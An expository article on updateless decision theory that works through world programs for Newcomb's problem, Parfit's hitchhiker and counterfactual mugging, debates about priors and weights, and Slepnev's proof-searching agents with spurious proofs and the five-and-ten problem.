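The first `if` represents the driver's prediction, and the second represents the agent's choice in town. Both call the agent with the input "town" in the same run, but the program reaches the second call only if the first returns "pay". A policy of paying returns −50, and a policy of refusing returns −1,000,000 based on the driver's call alone. The last line, which represents a free ride, never runs because the agent function would have to return "pay" for the driver and then something else for the same input in town.

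This is close to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, except that the agent has no decision to make if the driver predicts that it won't pay. Once in town, CDT and EDT agents would refuse to pay, for the same reasons they would take both boxes when they can see the million. The driver therefore leaves them in the desert. Leong reports a consensus on LessWrong that one ought to pay, and says the problem is surprisingly hard to define formally.

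### One policy, several calls

The programs differ in what the two calls receive as input and in whether one run can include both:

| Problem | Input to the predictor's or twin's call | Input to the agent's own call | Can one run include both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | blank | blank | yes |
| Twin dilemma | blank | blank | yes |
| Twin dilemma with labels | "column" | "row" | yes |
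| Counterfactual mugging | "heads" | "heads" | no |
| Transparent boxes | "full" | "full" or "empty" | yes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | "town" | "town" | yes, if the driver expects payment |

In all of these problems, a single policy determines the results of both calls. As with the absent-minded driver and the numbered copies, the agent can plan different answers only for different inputs. When the calls are in separate runs, a policy's value depends on more than one run, so the agent needs weights to combine the runs.

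MacDermott and colleagues compare what several theories recommend in three of these problems. The theories include FDT, introduced in *Functional Decision Theory*, under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere the function runs. They also include an updateless form of CDT, under which an agent picks the policy with the best physical effects without taking its observations into account.

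| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

EDT's advice changes when the boxes become transparent, because EDT takes the agent's observation as given. FDT doesn't, so its advice stays the same.

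Updateless CDT takes one box but defects against a twin, even though the world programs for the two problems contain the same pair of calls. MacDermott and colleagues model the predictor as responding to the agent's actual policy, so physically changing that policy also changes the prediction. The twin has its own compiled copy of the code, which a physical change to the agent's copy doesn't affect. The programs don't show this difference because they represent both the predictor and the twin as agent(). Anyone who thinks the difference matters has a reason to object to the programs themselves, not only to how Dai's theory evaluates them.

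### Inputs that are false of the world

When the boxes are transparent, the predictor calls agent("full") in every run, including runs where the large box ends up empty. A driver who leaves the agent in the desert has already called agent("town"). In both cases, the agent function receives an input that is false in the world where it is called.

Omega also does this in counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands tails and Omega runs the agent on "heads". That seems harmless, because the coin could have landed heads whatever the agent's policy was. But a hitchhiker who never pays cannot end up in town if the driver predicts perfectly. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* starts from this difficulty. Supposing that this hitchhiker is in town contradicts the rest of the story, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, including both "he pays" and "he doesn't pay". Yet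 the driver needs to know what the hitchhiker would do in town to decide whether to leave him behind.

One way out is to make the driver slightly fallible. Suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 10,000, and the driver gives everyone a lift if the number is 1 but predicts perfectly otherwise. Even if the number is 120, it could have been 1, so it makes sense to ask what the refuser would do in town. Leong objects that an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from one that rarely errs. If the agent's input includes a description of the driver, then "perfect" and "wrong once in 10,000 cases" are different inputs, and the function may return "refuse" for one and "pay" for the other, so we can't infer its answer in the original problem from its answer in the altered one.

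Leong also considers a driver who predicts whether it would be logically coherent for the agent to be in town. It is unclear what kind of agent couldn't coherently be there. If every statement follows from a contradiction, all impossible situations are logically equivalent, so describing the agent as committed to not paying in a certain impossible situation doesn't pick out any one of them.

Leong's own solution is to separate a situation from the input that represents it. Leong assigns a number to each of the three situations in the hitchhiker's story: waiting in the desert at the start, being in town, and being left in the desert. The agent uses its observations, which include the rules of the problem, to arrive at one of these numbers, and its decision algorithm takes the number and returns an action. The algorithm of a hitchhiker who never pays still returns an action for the number that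 stands for town, even though he will never get there. Leong defines what the hitchhiker "would do in town" as that action, so the driver can look it up without imagining an impossible world.

The world program for the hitchhiker already works like this. The string "town" is only a piece of data, and the function can process it wherever the agent happens to be. Leong noticed the overlap after rereading Dai's theory, and added a note to the post saying that UDT already used something very similar. A follow-up, *A Short Note on UDT*, makes the point general: a UDT policy maps inputs to outputs, not situations to outputs, and an agent must respond somehow to any input, even if it does nothing or crashes. (If agent("town") crashed, the program above would crash too, so a programmer who wanted to allow for this would have to add a line saying what the driver does.)

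Some predictors might put only agents with a particular source code in a given situation, regardless of how those agents would respond to any input. According to the note, UDT isn't designed for such cases, because no choice of policy would change how the predictor treats the agent.

A commenter on *A Short Note on UDT* thought that this solution gives up too much, because an observation no longer tells the agent something about the world and serves only to look up an entry in a policy. The commenter preferred to treat impossible situations as "real enough" for us to find the agent in them and trace what depends on its choice. The commenter said that replacing situations with observations was easier to describe but harder to reason with in unfamiliar examples. Leong replied that an agent would then need a logic that tolerates contradictions. There are probably several such logics, and Leong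 expected any argument for choosing one to rest ultimately on how agents respond to inputs.

Leong's approach is enough to calculate what world() returns, since that only requires the function's output for each input. But the commenter has identified a drawback. If the predictor also runs the agent on "full", an agent that receives this input can't conclude that the large box is full. It has to choose an action that works for both calls, and an agent that assumes the box is full because it sees a full box will take both boxes and never get the million.

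The program may also no longer describe the original problem, an issue Leong discusses in a later post, *Transparent Newcomb’s Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. If the agent literally sees a full box and the predictor is perfect, the agent is certain to take one box and has nothing left to decide. To get a decision problem, we have to relax an assumption. People usually replace "the agent sees a full box" with "the agent sees a full box or the predictor simulates it seeing one". Leong thinks this is a social convention about what counts as the same problem, and that mathematics can't show it is correct.

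A commenter disagreed and wrote a short Haskell program to show that taking two boxes is a consistent outcome. The predictor runs the agent on a simulated full box, sees it take both boxes, and leaves the real box empty. The commenter asked which part of the program Leong disputed, since the code contained all the premises. Leong accepted that the program was consistent, but said someone still had to argue that it represented the problem correctly. The usual statement is that you see a full box, not that you or a simulation of you sees one. The commenter then agreed that there was no real dispute, because Leong was trying to justify a reading that people were already using.

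## Where do the program's probabilities and payoffs come from?

The program for counterfactual mugging doesn't specify how much weight to give each of its two runs, world("heads") and world("tails"). In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai put the weights in a separate formula, under which the agent maximises half the utility of one run plus half the utility of the other. *Another attempt to explain UDT* gives the two runs equal weight "by assumption".

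### The same code with different weights

Let h be the weight of the heads run and 1 − h the weight of the tails run. Paying costs $100 on heads and brings $10,000 on tails, so its advantage over refusing is

10,000 × (1 − h) − 100 × h = 10,000 − 10,100h

| Weight of heads (h) | Advantage of paying |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $4,950 |
| 0.9 | $910 |
| 100/101 | $0 |
| 1 | −$100 |

An agent that sees heads and updates on it uses the bottom row, where refusing is worth $100 more. Moving the toss inside the program, with a first line that picks heads or tails at random, wouldn't rule out this reasoning. The code would then contain the fifty-fifty chance, but an agent that sees heads could still consider only the value of the rest of the run, and refusing would still be better.

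This makes it hard to use the $4,950 as an argument for paying. A modeller who averages over both runs has already assumed that an agent should still give weight to tails after seeing heads, which is the point in dispute. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), a LessWrong post, therefore looks for reasons that are not tautological. It considers an earlier commitment, concern for worlds that didn't happen, the suspicion that one is inside Omega's simulation, and dissatisfaction with every other theory.

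### Commitments made in advance

Before the toss, CDT and EDT agents also give each side of the coin a probability of ½. If they know about the game, they want to commit to paying. An agent that doesn't know which problems it will face can instead commit to acting in every future case as it would now want to bind itself to act. The post calls the resulting agent "Son of X", where X is the theory the agent followed when it made the commitment. On this account, the weights are the agent's ordinary probabilities at that time.

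The argument doesn't apply to an agent that is "born into" the problem, meaning one that faces Omega's request before it has had a chance to commit. It also matters whether the agent commits before Omega makes its prediction. Suppose Omega made its prediction yesterday, the agent makes its general commitment today, and Omega then asks for the $100. Son of CDT refuses, because today's commitment can't have caused yesterday's prediction, but Son of EDT can still pay, because the commitment is evidence of what Omega predicted.

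A causal theorist can accept all this and still call the payment irrational, just as some recommend a disposition to one-box but call the act itself irrational. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, describes a blackmailer who leaves alone people she knows are irrational enough to expose her even if doing so harms them. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests calling theories like Dai's "commitment theory", on the grounds that they don't answer the question CDT and EDT answer. The new name would resolve some of the disagreement, but an agent that has made no commitment would still need to know whether to pay.

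### Agents that would rewrite themselves

An EDT agent that can edit its own code has an even more direct reason to change. Before the toss, it can foresee that it will refuse to pay if the coin lands heads, so it expects to gain $4,950 by rewriting itself to pay. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) regard a decision theory as in some sense inconsistent if it recommends switching to another, and they ask which agents would not choose to modify themselves.

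The paper's simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. In the paper's model, self-modification fixes certain entries in the agent's policy. Every policy that includes self-modification has a corresponding *effective policy*, which produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot that would have resoldered its circuits only pretends to do so, and then behaves as the new circuits would have made it behave. The paper also assumes fairness, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on outward behaviour. The two policies are then equally good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers one that involves self-modification.

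Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation settles everything and leaves no later decision for the agent to trust. A realistic agent has to work some things out as they come up. UDT 1.0 is closer to this because it chooses one entry at a time, but they need stronger assumptions to prove a similar result for it. Their main version assumes that each self-modification changes only one entry and that the agent can estimate the value of its future choices about as well as if it knew what they would be. They compare such an estimate to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present all their results as sketches.

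These theorems show that the agent is stable as judged by its own prior, the probabilities it started with, but not that the prior is a good one. A UDT agent whose prior gave heads a probability of 0.999 would refuse to pay, and under the same assumptions it wouldn't want to change itself either. The theorems also don't give an EDT agent that has already seen heads a reason to become updateless for the sake of this toss, because by its current probabilities, rewriting itself to pay would lose it $100.

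### How far back should the agent go?

If the agent uses probabilities from before it saw the coin, someone has to specify how long before. The predictor can supply part of the answer. Demski and colleagues describe a mugging in which Omega asks for $10 on heads and may pay $100 on tails. The coin is biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts.

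Suppose all ten practice tosses land heads. With this prior, the probability of heads on the next toss is (number of heads + 1) / (number of tosses + 2), which is 11/12. Paying is worthwhile only if that probability is below 10/11. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing these ten tosses, the best policy is to refuse. But Omega might instead consider all the practice results the agent could have seen, and pay on tails with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would hand over the $10. Then the best policy is to pay regardless of what the practice tosses show.

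A UDT 1.1 agent starts with the same prior in both versions. It takes the practice tosses into account only in the version where Omega's prediction does too. In a world program, this difference would appear in the inputs that the predictor passes to agent(), so the code can determine which evidence the agent should act on, but it can't supply the agent's prior over biases.

For an agent with limited time to think, that starting point may be a poor guide. Demski and colleagues call such an agent's prior "terrible", because its beliefs can be almost anything until it has had time to make them coherent. Going back to the beginning would bind the agent to more or less arbitrary judgements. *Facts about the world that we cannot ignore* describes a similar difficulty. An agent that knows too little can't work out a good policy, so in practice it has to forget less, and it has to decide how much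 to forget.

### Weights as a measure of caring

In Dai's original theory, the ½ can instead express how much the agent cares about what happens in the tails program. *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats the probability distribution over programs as part of a representation of the agent's preferences. Seeing heads doesn't have to change how much the agent cares about the tails program, just as someone who learns that she lives in Spain doesn't have to care less about people in Peru.

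*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* points out that this reading can give even an agent born into the problem a reason to pay, if the agent gives enough credence to the existence of a world where the coin landed the other way. It gives an orthodox CDT agent no reason to pay, since nothing the agent does on heads can cause a payment in another world. The reading is much less natural when the "coin" is a mathematical fact, because the agent would have to care about an impossible world.

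An agent that has never cared about the tails run can consistently keep its $100. So this reading explains why some agents pay, but it doesn't show that every agent should. A later LessWrong post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, objects that the reading is only a "formal trick", because nobody cares about alternate realities without believing at some level that they are real. It argues that without a prior commitment, updateless advice rests on metaphysical claims that most people don't immediately accept. The author has some sympathy for those claims but wants people to state them openly.

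One commenter replied that an agent can have ordinary beliefs about what exists and count an action as good if it belongs to the best strategy. Another compared this with a single game of poker against an alien the player will never meet again. The best strategy may be to roll a die and, on some rolls, fold a hand even though raising would have the higher expected value. On those rolls the player folds, and nobody thinks this requires a theory of alternate realities. The author answered that our intuitions about poker come from playing it repeatedly, when a reputation for sticking to a strategy has causal benefits. On this account, the poker case gives no reason to judge acts by the strategies they belong to unless one already does so.

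*Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* attributes most of the force of the case for UDT to the trouble other theories have with self-locating beliefs, such as the absent-minded driver's probability of being at the first intersection. Some ways of forming these beliefs leave an agent open to a set of bets that is sure to lose it money. UDT avoids the problem by never using such beliefs. This is a reason to abandon the other theories, but the post acknowledges that it leaves open how to choose UDT's prior. A commenter doubted that anyone can do without self-locating beliefs, since we need some view of how likely our own observations would be in each possible world.

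### Whose utility the program returns

The last line of a world program also involves a choice by the modeller. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, world() returns one player's payoff. Someone who thinks the twins ought to care about each other might return the sum of the two payoffs instead:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| Defect | 5 | 4 |

Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent cooperates too. The case was worth discussing because the individual's gain conflicted with the joint result, and the change removes that conflict.

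A reader who only compares whole policies could easily miss this. Cooperation beats defection by 3 to 2 when we count one player's payoff, and by 6 to 4 when we count the sum of both players' payoffs. So we can't tell from the agent's cooperation whether it cares about its twin or has only noticed that their moves will match.

The same ambiguity came up in the comments on Dai's 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Dai described a population of mostly updateless agents with a few CDT agents among them. Random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and neither player can tell which kind of agent the other is. Suppose 10% are CDT agents, and use the payoffs above for a single player. If the updateless agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the 2 they would get if everyone defected. The CDT agents average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 4.7. A CDT agent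 in this population does not want to become updateless, which weakens one of the main arguments for UDT.

One commenter suggested that the updateless agents do worse because they care about a larger group, not because of their decision theory. Dai disagreed, arguing that an updateless agent would exploit another one if it could do so without bad consequences for itself, for example in a game where it alone decides whether to attack. The code for that game calls the agent only once, so the attacker has no matching move to consider and chooses based on its own payoff. The commenter admitted having trouble formalising the difference between caring about other agents and reasoning that leads to cooperation with them.

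The commenter then proposed going back further, to an agent that has just woken up and has not yet opened the envelope containing its utility function. This agent could commit to cooperating with every other agent in the same position, and expect to gain by it. It would average over possible payoff lines as well as over the coin. To do this, it would need a prior over utility functions, so someone would again have to choose the weights.

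### From the physical world to a program

In the small programs, the modeller can name a variable `balance` and return it as the payoff, but real preferences are about the physical world. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai proposed treating the universe itself as a program that runs the agent as a subroutine, or more generally as a mathematical object that contains the agent. The programmer would translate our preferences about the universe into preferences about how that program runs.

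Dai called a faithful translation of this kind a major open problem. A program that computed the motion of every particle would have no variable for money or a good life. Someone would have to specify which patterns in its execution history count as either. If they got this wrong, the agent could choose perfectly by its own standard and still do something we didn't want. A commenter on the post compared such an AI to engineering software with a random building plan, which is powerful but solves a problem nobody needed solved. The commenter added that people can act on their preferences but can't write them all down for a machine.

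An agent that is uncertain which program our universe is needs preferences about every candidate. Dai considered the extreme case, the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. The agent would then need a utility function over all of mathematics, perhaps a ranking of statements in set theory. It would try to "optimize" the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it is able to reason about.

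Dai suggested this as the default setting for a general decision theory, because we can't rule out that all these structures exist, or that we care about some of them directly. In such a multiverse, a structure's weight is naturally read as how much the agent cares about it. The weight can't be the probability that the structure exists, since they all do. The tails run of counterfactual mugging also exists there, so the agent that pays $100 on heads is helping someone who really receives $10,000.

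### Dai's later doubts

By 2023 Dai was "really not sure" that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he recalled that UDT had once looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several problems at once. He now thought its main lesson was that decision theory is harder than anyone had realised. Several of the open problems he listed concern the agent's preferences.

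One difficulty is that people seem to have *indexical values*, meaning preferences that depend on who or where they are. Before the twins learn who is the row player and who is the column player, both can agree that mutual cooperation is best. Once a selfish twin learns that she is the row player, she would rather defect while the column player cooperates. Her earlier self would want to prevent this, so her values aren't stable when she reflects on them. Dai observed that UDT avoids this difficulty only by assuming that agents have no indexical values. Its utility function takes the execution histories of programs as input and can't refer to "whichever of these players I turn out to be".

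He also questioned the step that turns self-locating probabilities into preferences, asking where those preferences are supposed to come from. He wrote in the comments that UDT converts such puzzles into ethical problems, "but we don't have a great track record of solving ethical problems". Another commenter accepted the prior in a related theory as subjective, since agents with a given prior will tend to do well in the worlds that prior favours. Dai said he would find that answer pretty unsatisfying.

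Dai has since written that he no longer fully endorses UDT, although he still prefers it to any other specific approach he knows. He added that if he follows something like it in the future, it will be because he thinks at that time that it is right, not because he once committed himself to it.

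## How can an agent choose the output of a program that is already fixed?

The world program for Newcomb's problem takes no input. It is a constant program, so its code alone fixes its output, just as the expression 2 + 3 fixes the number 5. If agent() doesn't randomise, it also has only one possible output. If that output is 1, then world() returns 1,000,000 and it is logically impossible for agent() to return 2, but Dai's agent still has to compare returning 1 with returning 2.

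A reader can get around the fixed output by replacing agent() with 1 or 2. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, observe that anyone who can swap agents in and out of a problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, "which is most of the work". An agent inside the world has only the world's code, which includes the agent's own. Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* gives a method such an agent could follow.

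### Searching for proofs

Slepnev's agent looks for formal proofs, which are chains of reasoning that a machine can check line by line. It wants proofs of statements of the form

agent() == A implies world() == U

for various actions A and utilities U. It goes through every proof up to a maximum length, finds the statement with the largest U, and returns the A from that statement. As code, the method might look like this:

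```python
def agent():
    best_action = 0
    best_utility = float("-inf")
    for action, utility in proved_pairs(MAX_LENGTH):
        if utility > best_utility:
            best_action = action
            best_utility = utility
    return best_action
```

The function proved_pairs lists every pair (A, U) for which it finds a proof. It reads the code of agent() and world() as text and never runs either, so the search always ends. If it finds no proofs, the agent returns 0, one of the fixes Slepnev suggested when a commenter raised this case.

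In Newcomb's problem, two of the proofs are easy. They follow the two runs worked through earlier and show that agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000 and that agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000. Neither proof depends on how the agent works. The agent finds both proofs and returns 1, because 1,000,000 is larger than 1,000.

### Why false premises do no harm

The agent returns 1, so the statement "agent() == 2" is false. In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so any implication that starts from a false statement is true. The implication the agent used, "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000", is therefore true, but so is "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000000000". An agent that found a proof of the second implication would take both boxes.

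Suppose the agent did find a proof that if it returns 2, world() returns a billion. A billion would be the largest U, so the agent would return 2, and world() would then have to return a billion. But the program returns 1,000 when the agent takes both boxes, so the agent would have proved something false. Slepnev has the agent use a system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and few mathematicians expect those axioms to prove a falsehood. Any implication the agent acts on must therefore be correct, because acting on it makes its premise true.

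The agent might also find a misleadingly low value for an action. A commenter on *What a reduction of “could” could look like* showed why this can't happen in Newcomb's problem. If the agent could prove both "agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000" and "agent() == 2 implies world() == 0", it could combine them to prove that agent() is not 2. A few more lines would then prove that agent() == 2 implies a billion, since a false premise implies anything. We have just seen that no such proof exists. (The length limit has to leave room for the extra lines.)

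This argument shows that the agent will return 1, but the agent can't prove in advance which action it will take. If it could prove that it won't return 2, it could also prove anything about returning 2. The argument assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so the agent can't rule out that its search will find a contradiction, and with it a proof that two-boxing pays a billion. A complete record of the agent's run would also prove what it returns, but that record would be far longer than the proofs the agent examines.

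If the agent knows how it will decide, its axioms can contradict each other. In the comments, one reader proposed giving the agent an extra axiom, that it never takes an action when it gets more from another. From the two Newcomb implications, the agent could then prove that it returns 1. That makes agent() == 2 false, so agent() == 2 implies anything, including world() == 1000000000. By the extra axiom, the agent then doesn't return 1, which is a contradiction. The commenter who pointed this out concluded that the rule for turning arguments into actions shouldn't be part of the theory in which the agent looks for arguments.

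### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that relies on a source of true statements other than its own complete search can still choose badly, as a further comment on Slepnev's post shows. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent chooses action 1 and 5 if it chooses action 2. Instead of looking for proofs, the agent uses a function that estimates how probable various implications are. The function gives a probability of 99% to "agent() == 1 implies world() == 1" and to "agent() == 2 implies world() == 5", so the agent chooses action 2 and gets 5 instead of 1,000. Both implications turn out to be true, the first because its premise is false, so the high probabilities were justified even though they led the agent to the worse action.

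Proofs can mislead an agent in the same way. In the five-and-ten problem, which Demski and Garrabrant use to show this, the agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money:

```python
def world():
    return 10 if agent() == 10 else 5
```

Their agent spends some time looking for a proof of a statement of the form

agent() == 5 implies world() == x, and agent() == 10 implies world() == y

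where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail, but if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5.

To see why, let P be the statement "agent() == 5 implies world() == 5, and agent() == 10 implies world() == 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search will find it.
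2. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
3. World() then returns 5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because its premise, agent() == 10, is false.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true.

These four steps also work in the agent's proof system, since they only concern what two short programs do. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P. So P has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

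The agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that taking it would bring nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns down the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step in the proof is valid, so the agent won't find a mistake by thinking longer.

Slepnev's 2010 agent would take the $10 as long as its search reached the short proof that agent() == 10 implies world() == 10, because it compares all the values it has found and 10 is more than the 5 it can get from the other bill. The agent in *Embedded Agency* acts on any proof that favours the $5, without checking whether another proof gives the $10 a higher value. It could instead search from the shortest proofs up and act on the first ones it finds about either bill. That also works here, but Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can be short and hardly grow when the world becomes harder to predict.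 If a world program runs a long computation before handing over the $10, the genuine proof has to follow that computation, but the spurious one doesn't.

People take the $10 without difficulty, even if they're certain that they will. When asked what would happen if they took the $5, they might think of something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind!", but that only gives them a reason against the $5, which they were going to reject anyway. The formal agent's absurd prediction is instead about the $10, the better option.

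A common suggestion is that a real agent is never certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. This helps with calculating the probability of an outcome given an action, which is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. For an action the agent is sure not to take, this is 0/0. A small chance of a hardware fault makes the division possible, but the result may be useless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Turning right is then strong evidence of damage, which would have many other bad effects, so the agent keeps turning left even if the road on the right is better.

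The agent could also try each action at random now and then and learn from the results, but an action may have different results when the agent takes it habitually. In another example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals as a random experiment, it may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted the theft. If stealing were its normal policy, the interviewer would see this in the code and not hire it.

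### A proof searcher that misleads its agent

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for UDT. In March 2012 Slepnev published a worked example, *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. In it, the agent gets a proof from another function, find_proof(), instead of searching for one itself, and checks that the proof is valid before acting on it.

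```python
def world():
    if agent(find_proof()) == 1:
        return 5
    return 10
```

Action 1 is worth 5 and any other action is worth 10. The agent checks whether it has received a valid proof of a statement of this form, for some action a and utility u:

agent(find_proof()) == a implies world() == u, and agent(find_proof()) != a implies world() <= u

Such a statement means that a leads to u and that nothing else leads to more. If the proof is valid, the agent returns a. If not, it tries another way to solve the problem.

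Let X be the statement of this form in which a is 1 and u is 5. In Slepnev's example, find_proof() searches through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns it to the agent. If X has a proof, the agent checks it, finds no error and returns 1. World() then returns 5, as the first half of X requires, and the second half is true because its premise is false. So if X has a proof, X is true. The proof system can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem X has a proof. The agent therefore takes action 1 and gets 5, although it could have had 10.

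Slepnev was less troubled by find_proof(), which is deliberately written to look for one particular bad argument, than by the possibility that a programmer could build something similar by accident. Suppose world() does a long calculation before it returns the 10. The natural proof that action 2 is best must now include the steps of this calculation, but the spurious proof for action 1 need not. A programmer might reasonably design the searcher to start with actions likely to have short proofs, and it could then find the spurious proof first. If world() returned 0 instead of 10 after the long calculation, the same searcher might lead the agent to the right action for a spurious reason, and a test on that problem would not reveal the flaw.

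Valid mathematics isn't enough to make the "mathematical intuition subroutine" in Dai's original theory safe, because a valid argument can lead the agent to choose the worse action.

### Taking any action that the system rules out

Slepnev had already published a fix in December 2011, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. The length limit in his 2010 method bothered him because it is an arbitrary number in the agent's code that nothing in the world program determines. But without a limit, the agent still has to stop searching at some point, and it might stop at a spurious proof before it reaches a genuine one.

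The new agent avoids the limit by using a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. To find out whether a statement has a proof, the agent describes a program that searches for one and stops when it succeeds, and asks the oracle whether that program stops. The agent then follows three steps:

1. If the proof system proves agent() != a for some action a, return a.
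2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a utility u such that the system proves "agent() == a implies world() == u". If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

Slepnev called the first step playing chicken with the universe. Nesov had stated the rule in April of that year: "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". An agent that follows this rule takes any action the system proves it won't take. A system that proves only true statements can therefore never prove that the agent won't take a particular action.

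Slepnev used two lemmas to show that this agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

*Lemma 1. The system proves that agent() == 1 implies world() == 1000000, and that agent() == 2 implies world() == 1000.* The two short proofs are the same as before and use only the code of world().

*Lemma 2. The system proves no other utility for either action.* Suppose the system also proved that agent() == 1 implies world() == 42. By Lemma 1, agent() == 1 would then imply that world() returns both 42 and 1,000,000, which is impossible, so the system would prove agent() != 1. The agent would then return 1 in step 1, and the system would have proved something false. (If the system also proved agent() != 2 and the agent checked that first, the agent would return 2, and the system would still have proved something false.) The argument for action 2 is the same.

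So in step 2 the agent can find only 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, and in step 3 it returns 1. In the five-and-ten problem, the same reasoning rules out a proof that taking the $10 brings nothing. Together with the obvious proof that taking the $10 brings $10, it would prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, and the agent would then take it.

If Lemma 2 failed, the proof system would be *unsound*, meaning that it proves something false. Slepnev at first wrote that the system would be inconsistent, but a reader pointed out that this doesn't follow, because an unsound system can still be consistent. For example, if arithmetic is consistent, we can add the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" without creating a contradiction. Lemma 2 therefore depends on the system being sound. The system itself can't prove Lemma 2, for much the same reason that the 2010 agent couldn't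 predict its own choice, but we can prove it in a stronger theory, such as the usual axioms of set theory.

One commenter asked why such an agent is needed when one that simply returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem. Slepnev replied that his agent works for many world programs. His proof also carries over to the twin prisoner's dilemma, for example. With the payoffs used earlier, the agent proves that cooperating implies a payoff of 3 and defecting implies 2, so it cooperates. His approach also defines the best action without relying on a length limit: if the system proves that one action is best, the agent takes it.

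The main drawback is that nobody can build the agent, because it needs a halting oracle, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Another commenter doubted that even an imaginary oracle would work, since a halting oracle for ordinary programs can't answer questions about programs that consult it, and both agent() and world() do so. Slepnev answered that the agent uses the oracle only to check the program that searches for proofs, which doesn't itself consult the oracle. That program does try to prove statements about programs that use the oracle, but for Newcomb's problem the proofs apparently need to assume only that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question.

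The agent also gives up whenever some action has no provable result. Slepnev said this often happens in games between players in asymmetrical positions, and that he had no good solution for those games.

A reader suggested using a little randomness to block spurious proofs. If every action has some small probability, the agent can estimate what tends to happen when it takes each one. Slepnev objected that the random choices at different calls would have to match. Suppose an agent that normally takes one box occasionally takes both at random. If the random choice at the predictor's call doesn't have to match, the opaque box will usually be full on those occasions, and two-boxing will seem to be worth $1,001,000. The agent gets the right answer only if someone links the random choices at the two calls, which requires already knowing where all the copies of the agent are.

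### An ideal that can't judge other agents

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) examined a simpler version of the method. A *counterpossible* is a claim about what would happen if something logically impossible were true. One of their examples concerns the unsolved question of whether P equals NP, roughly whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. We can say that internet encryption would fail if P equaled NP, and this claim would still seem reasonable after someone had proved that P does not equal NP. In formal logic, though, an impossible premise implies every conclusion.

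Their algorithm takes the code of a world and of an agent and identifies the agent's best action. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, and for each outcome it checks whether arithmetic proves that any of the actions implies it. It returns the first action for which it finds a proof. In the twin dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, it first looks for an action that provably leads to 5. It finds none, moves on to 3, finds that cooperating leads to 3, and returns "cooperate".

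The algorithm doesn't include Nesov's rule, but something similar happens when an agent uses it to choose its own action. Suppose arithmetic proves that the agent won't take action a. Then it also proves that a implies the best outcome on the list, since a false premise implies anything, so the algorithm will stop at the best outcome. If it returns a, arithmetic has proved something false. If it returns another action, that action provably leads to the best outcome, so the choice is a good one. If there is no action that arithmetic proves the agent won't take, spurious proofs of this kind can't arise. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

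Soares and Fallenstein called the approach extremely powerful. The agent doesn't have to find copies of itself in the world program beforehand, even if a predictor has written the agent's procedure in different code, because any proof about the outcome must account for those copies. They also accepted the need for a halting oracle, since they wanted to define the best action, not write a practical program. They were more concerned about worlds with chance in them, and about agents that try to predict each other by searching for proofs. It may then be impossible to prove in arithmetic what any action leads to.

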